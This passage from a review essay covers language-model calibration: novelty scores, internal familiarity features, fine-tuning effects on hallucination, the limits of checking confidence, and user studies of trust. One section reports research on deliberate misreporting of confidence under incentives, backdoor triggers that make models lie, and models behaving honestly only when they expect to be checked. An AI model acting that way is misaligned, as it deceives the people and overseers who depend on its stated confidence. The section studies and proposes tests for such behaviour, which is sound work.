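Liu, Pourreza and colleagues avoided reference data. One of their scores normally requires the average vector of the training data, which they replaced with the point where the model's scores for all possible next tokens vary least. They can calculate this point from the model's weights. They then used the scores to separate right from wrong answers to commonsense questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the modified score had an AUROC of 0.661, and another, based on how close the model was to choosing a different token, reached 0.692, compared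 with 0.632 for perplexity. Without reference data, however, these scores are closer to token-probability confidence than to a measure of novelty.

Comparing texts also can't reveal that a fact has changed since training, because the question looks the same before and after the change.

### Signs of familiarity inside the model

Even without reference data, a model's activations may show whether it recognises a subject. Ferrando et al., in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in the activations that represent known and unknown entities. Changing activity along these directions could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Directions found in a base model also affected refusals in its chat version, which suggests that chat tuning reused an existing mechanism.

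In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. In a chat, "can't answer" features are active by default and make the model decline, but features for well-known names switch them off. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because it didn't recognise the name, but answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport.

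This mechanism can also cause mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Apparently the name was familiar enough to activate these features, even though the model hadn't learned the answer. These are case studies of single prompts, and some interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

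Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something about a subject, not whether its answer is true. They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they attributed the mistake to an association with the subject, such as answering "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of mistake from right answers.

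| Signal | Mistakes from associations | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

This result is partly due to the method, which selects mistakes that the model produces in much the same way as right answers. Such mistakes were also a minority, at 1,406 of 8,787. Even for the most popular subjects, they made up only 14% of all answers, while other mistakes made up 34%.

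Training the model to refuse didn't solve the problem. After training on mistakes that didn't come from an association, Llama 3 8B refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions where an association had led it to a mistake, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly.

### How fine-tuning affects answers to unfamiliar questions

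Recognising that a question is unfamiliar doesn't determine how a model will respond. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that the response depends on fine-tuning examples about things the base model didn't know. The model struggles to learn the right answer to each of these, but it can reduce its total loss by learning one "blind guess" for all of them:

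P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here P is a distribution over responses, sᵢ is the target response or reward for unfamiliar example i, and L is the loss. For multiple-choice questions, the best blind guess gives each letter a probability equal to how often that letter is the target.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on exam questions. For one model, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. For another, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C. If the correct answers to new questions are spread evenly over the four letters, the 25% probabilities are calibrated, while the 50% probabilities are overconfident by 25 points.

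On trivia, labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" taught the model to give that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Labelling the same number of random questions this way didn't teach it to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

Rewards had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining lost 3 points, and to abstain when it lost none.

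### Combining novelty with confidence

Ren and colleagues tested whether a novelty score helps choose good outputs. They ranked outputs by perplexity, relative distance, or the sum of the two percentile ranks. They measured quality with human ratings for summaries and an automatic metric for translations. The table gives the rank correlation with quality, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

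| Score | Summaries, source only | Summaries, all datasets | Translations, source only | Translations, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Both | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

Combining the scores helped little or not at all on source data, but it beat either score alone when the test included unfamiliar data. The models were small and specialised, and are now obsolete. The correlations measure ranking, not calibration.

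A detector can fail to flag a new dataset as unfamiliar and still predict output quality well. In translation, the relative distance rated a set of legal texts as more familiar than the source test data. The legal texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them better than any other unfamiliar set.

Li and colleagues, working mostly with image classifiers, found no consistent benefit from combining distance and confidence. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues' finding, because Li and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to identify which dataset a picture came from, not whether the classifier had labelled it correctly. They also found that training a classifier to make uncertain predictions on unfamiliar pictures lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones.

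A combination helps when familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together and the same confidence means different accuracy for each. Kamath and colleagues' mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions was a case of this kind. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 45 of 50 right | 25 of 50 right |
| Unfamiliar | 30 of 50 right | 5 of 50 right |

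A system that can accept only 50 answers would get 75% right if it chose at random from the high-confidence answers, 70% if it chose from the familiar ones, and 90% if it chose from those that are both.

If every question were unfamiliar, a yes-or-no detector would provide no useful information. If the model were equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar questions at each confidence level, rejecting the unfamiliar ones would only reduce the number of answers. A developer needs labelled examples of unfamiliar questions to find out whether either of these is true.

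Even the best 50 answers include five mistakes that neither signal can detect. Cheang and colleagues recommend fact-checking against outside sources to catch such mistakes.

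## Relying on confidence where nobody can check the answer

Fact-checking works only if some outside source has the answer. A government might ask a model how a new tax will affect employment in ten years, or a company might ask whether a large program has a flaw that its own engineers can't find. They get an answer and a confidence, and have nothing to compare them with. This suggests an argument:

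1. People most need a model's confidence where they cannot check its answer.
2. Researchers can measure calibration only where they can check answers.
3. Good calibration on one set of questions does not ensure good calibration on another.
4. So confidence is least tested where people need it most, and tests elsewhere don't fill the gap.

The first two premises are enough to show that the tests use the wrong questions. The third is needed because, without it, good results on checkable questions might be enough to justify trusting the model's confidence on uncheckable ones. Experiments support the third premise, and so does theory, because two sets of questions can look identical without labels and still differ in how often the model is right.

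### Where the argument comes from

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an early version of this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. If a medical system made a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, a doctor might never review it. They wanted systems to detect when they were performing badly, but noted that developers have many labelled examples during training and few or none once a system is in use.

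They also thought it might be possible to estimate the error rate from unlabelled data by assuming, for instance, that certain errors are independent. This assumption may not hold for language models. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a comparison of people and chatbots, found that pairs of models tended to be accurate, confident and overconfident on the same items. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

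Kadavath and colleagues worried about honesty when AI systems "have some knowledge or insight that humans lack". Models are pretrained to imitate human writing, so the study's experiments couldn't separate the truth from what people say. If experts share a false belief and write it into an answer key, a model that gives the false answer 95% confidence will look well calibrated.

More recently, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, studied ways to get accurate answers on tasks too hard for people to label, either by training on easier questions or by using no labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they warn that a flaw in such a method "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

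They tested this on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions. A good method should give the solutions extreme scores, because each is right or wrong, and give the opinions middling scores. They measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the mathematics, where 50% would mean the opinions contributed equally. No method trained without labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked the solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. But opinions have no right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about factual questions that are too hard to check.

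### Other ways to check

The second premise is too strong, because forecasts can be checked once the event happens, and researchers can then score the model's confidence. But the user has to act before then, and a model that predicts the effect of a tax after ten years will be long obsolete by the time anyone knows the result. Short-term forecasts can substitute for long-term ones only if calibration carries over from one to the other, which is the third premise again.

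A computer can check a mathematical proof that few people could follow, which made it possible to measure a model's overconfidence about which open conjectures it could prove. Nobody needs the model's confidence once a computer has accepted a proof, but confidence is still useful for deciding which problems to attempt and for the many questions that have no formal statement.

Sometimes a record contains the answer even though people can't work it out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had them pick the man's. The researchers chose this task because models are much better at it than people, and the data include each writer's gender. Such tests come closer to the questions in the argument than ordinary exams do. Without an answer key, however, a method can miss the pattern that determines the right answer.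 The study's label-free method did no better than guessing on a task the researchers built so that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun.

Researchers can also look for contradictions, which they can find without an answer key. Suppose a model gives 70% to each of many events happening and 50% to the same events not happening. Exactly one statement in each pair will be true, so half of the statements will be true, but their average probability is 60%. The model is overconfident by at least 10 points on average, whichever events happen. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found contradictions of this kind in forecasts by GPT-4.

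Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one. A model that always gives one outcome 90% and its opposite 10% is consistent, but the outcome it favors might happen only half the time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites earlier work that found little or no correlation between answering reworded questions consistently and answering them correctly.

### Ranking, scale and human experts

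A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions may still be more confident in the answers that are more likely to be right. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) seems to support this at first. Three models listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Dermatologists agreed more often with the diagnoses that had higher ratings, although the ratings were too high throughout.

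The average rating of the models' top diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, and it barely changed between cases the dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. The ratings probably separated first guesses from later ones much better than they separated easy patients from difficult ones. A clinic deciding which patients to refer needs a ranking that separates patients by difficulty. Without labels, it can't tell whether a ranking still holds.

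Larger models might make the third premise matter less by being well calibrated nearly everywhere. But in tests so far, their calibration improved mainly because their accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already high. Nobody knows whether accuracy has also risen on questions whose answers can't be checked, and people will probably ask more capable models harder questions.

Human experts are overconfident too, and people rely on them anyway. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that models' confidence was slightly more accurate than people's on average, but that models, unlike people, largely failed to learn from experience. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found that GPT-4, now an old model, was more accurate than people, but people's confidence followed changes in their accuracy more closely. If a model's advice is rejected just because nobody has tested its confidence,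 a good objection is that the confidence of the expert who would replace it may be untested too, though this doesn't make the model's stated confidence any more reliable.

### Honest mistakes and misreported confidence

So far the argument assumes that a model reports its best estimate, but it might report a number that serves some other purpose. Suppose a model reports its estimates accurately on exam questions and is perfectly calibrated there, but on policy questions it states 95% confidence when it estimates a 60% chance of being right. Its exam results would look the same as those of a model that always reports its best estimate but misjudges policy questions. Some labelled policy questions would be enough to correct the second model, but they might not help with the first if it reports accurately whenever it predicts that its answers will be checked.

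*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, separates ordinary errors from strategic deception, which serves a goal and often depends on incentives or on whether the model is being tested. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident replies, a model trained on their preferences may learn to overstate its confidence, even without planning to.

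Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested the effect of incentives directly. In their game, a user either does a task herself or pays a model to attempt it. If success is worth r, doing the task herself costs e and the model's fee is c, she should delegate when the chance of success is above

1 − (e − c) / r

With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, this is 70%. The model earns its fee whether or not it succeeds, so it gains from sounding confident, but after a failure the user may not trust it in the next round. They prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame each failure on bad luck, and the model could bluff without losing her trust.

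They then put a language model in this role and gave it the true probability of success for each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. The model can't have simply misjudged its own ability, because the prompt contained the correct probability.

In a second test, the model had to estimate its own chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
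|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy of answers with at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

An ordinary calibration test is like the first column, so it would have found only half of the overconfidence. The user in the game also learns whether each delegated task succeeded, and a model would have even less incentive to protect its reputation where nobody can check. The harm was smaller when the agents were more able, but in calculations where every agent misreported, a trusting user still lost 36% of the possible gains from delegation even when all the agents were highly able.

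Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had models rate how likely their answer was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. When models gave deceptive answers, they often rated defensibility much higher than truth. A low truth rating identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested a falsehood and up to 0.89 when it didn't. This is encouraging because the method only requires asking the model a question.

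Researchers trained some models to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. These models got at least 90% of ordinary questions right, yet some rated their false answers as likely to be true. *Truthful AI* (2021) had warned that developers might build a system that seems truthful until a special condition makes it lie.

These experiments show that models can misreport confidence when researchers give them an incentive to do so, instruct them to or train them to. None shows a model in ordinary use doing this specifically on questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers could look for this with questions whose answers they know but haven't published. They would randomly divide the questions into two groups, then tell the model that they will check its answers in the first group and can't check them in the second. If the model stated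 higher confidence in the second group, an honest misjudgement of the subject couldn't explain the difference.

### How people respond

Unreliable confidence does less harm if people discount it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer or decline each of six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

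| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Right answers | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |

People's average confidence was almost equal to their accuracy without AI or payment, but 66 points too high with AI. Paid participants with access to AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, though they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

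Access to AI advice reduced the share of questions that people declined from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The share also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Reminding people of the payment before every question helped a little, but those with AI still declined only 8% of questions, compared with 41% for those without it. The effects may differ in size when the advice is usually right, because people then have good reason to follow it. The experiments varied whether people had access to an answer, not how confident the AI sounded.

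Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, varied the displayed confidence in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots had a high-confidence indicator, such as 85%, and others a low one, such as 30%. People rated the accuracy of the high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and the low-confidence ones at 3.62. The indicator had little effect, perhaps because participants saw only one screenshot and had no decision to make. One of eight other users interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer.

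Firm wording may matter more than a number. When Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers, participants said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one the model had rated as easier to defend. Displayed certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), that confidence averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

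Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust fell sharply after wrong answers, and most sharply when the chatbot had been confident. The researchers suggest that displayed confidence should err on the low side. However, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that underconfident AI led people to reject useful advice, so the AI improved their accuracy less.

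People can lower their trust in a model after it makes a confident mistake only if they find out about the mistake. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. Participants' confidence in their own judgement moved towards the AI's, and the effect lasted after they stopped working with it. Telling them immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect, but nobody can do that when the answer is unknown.
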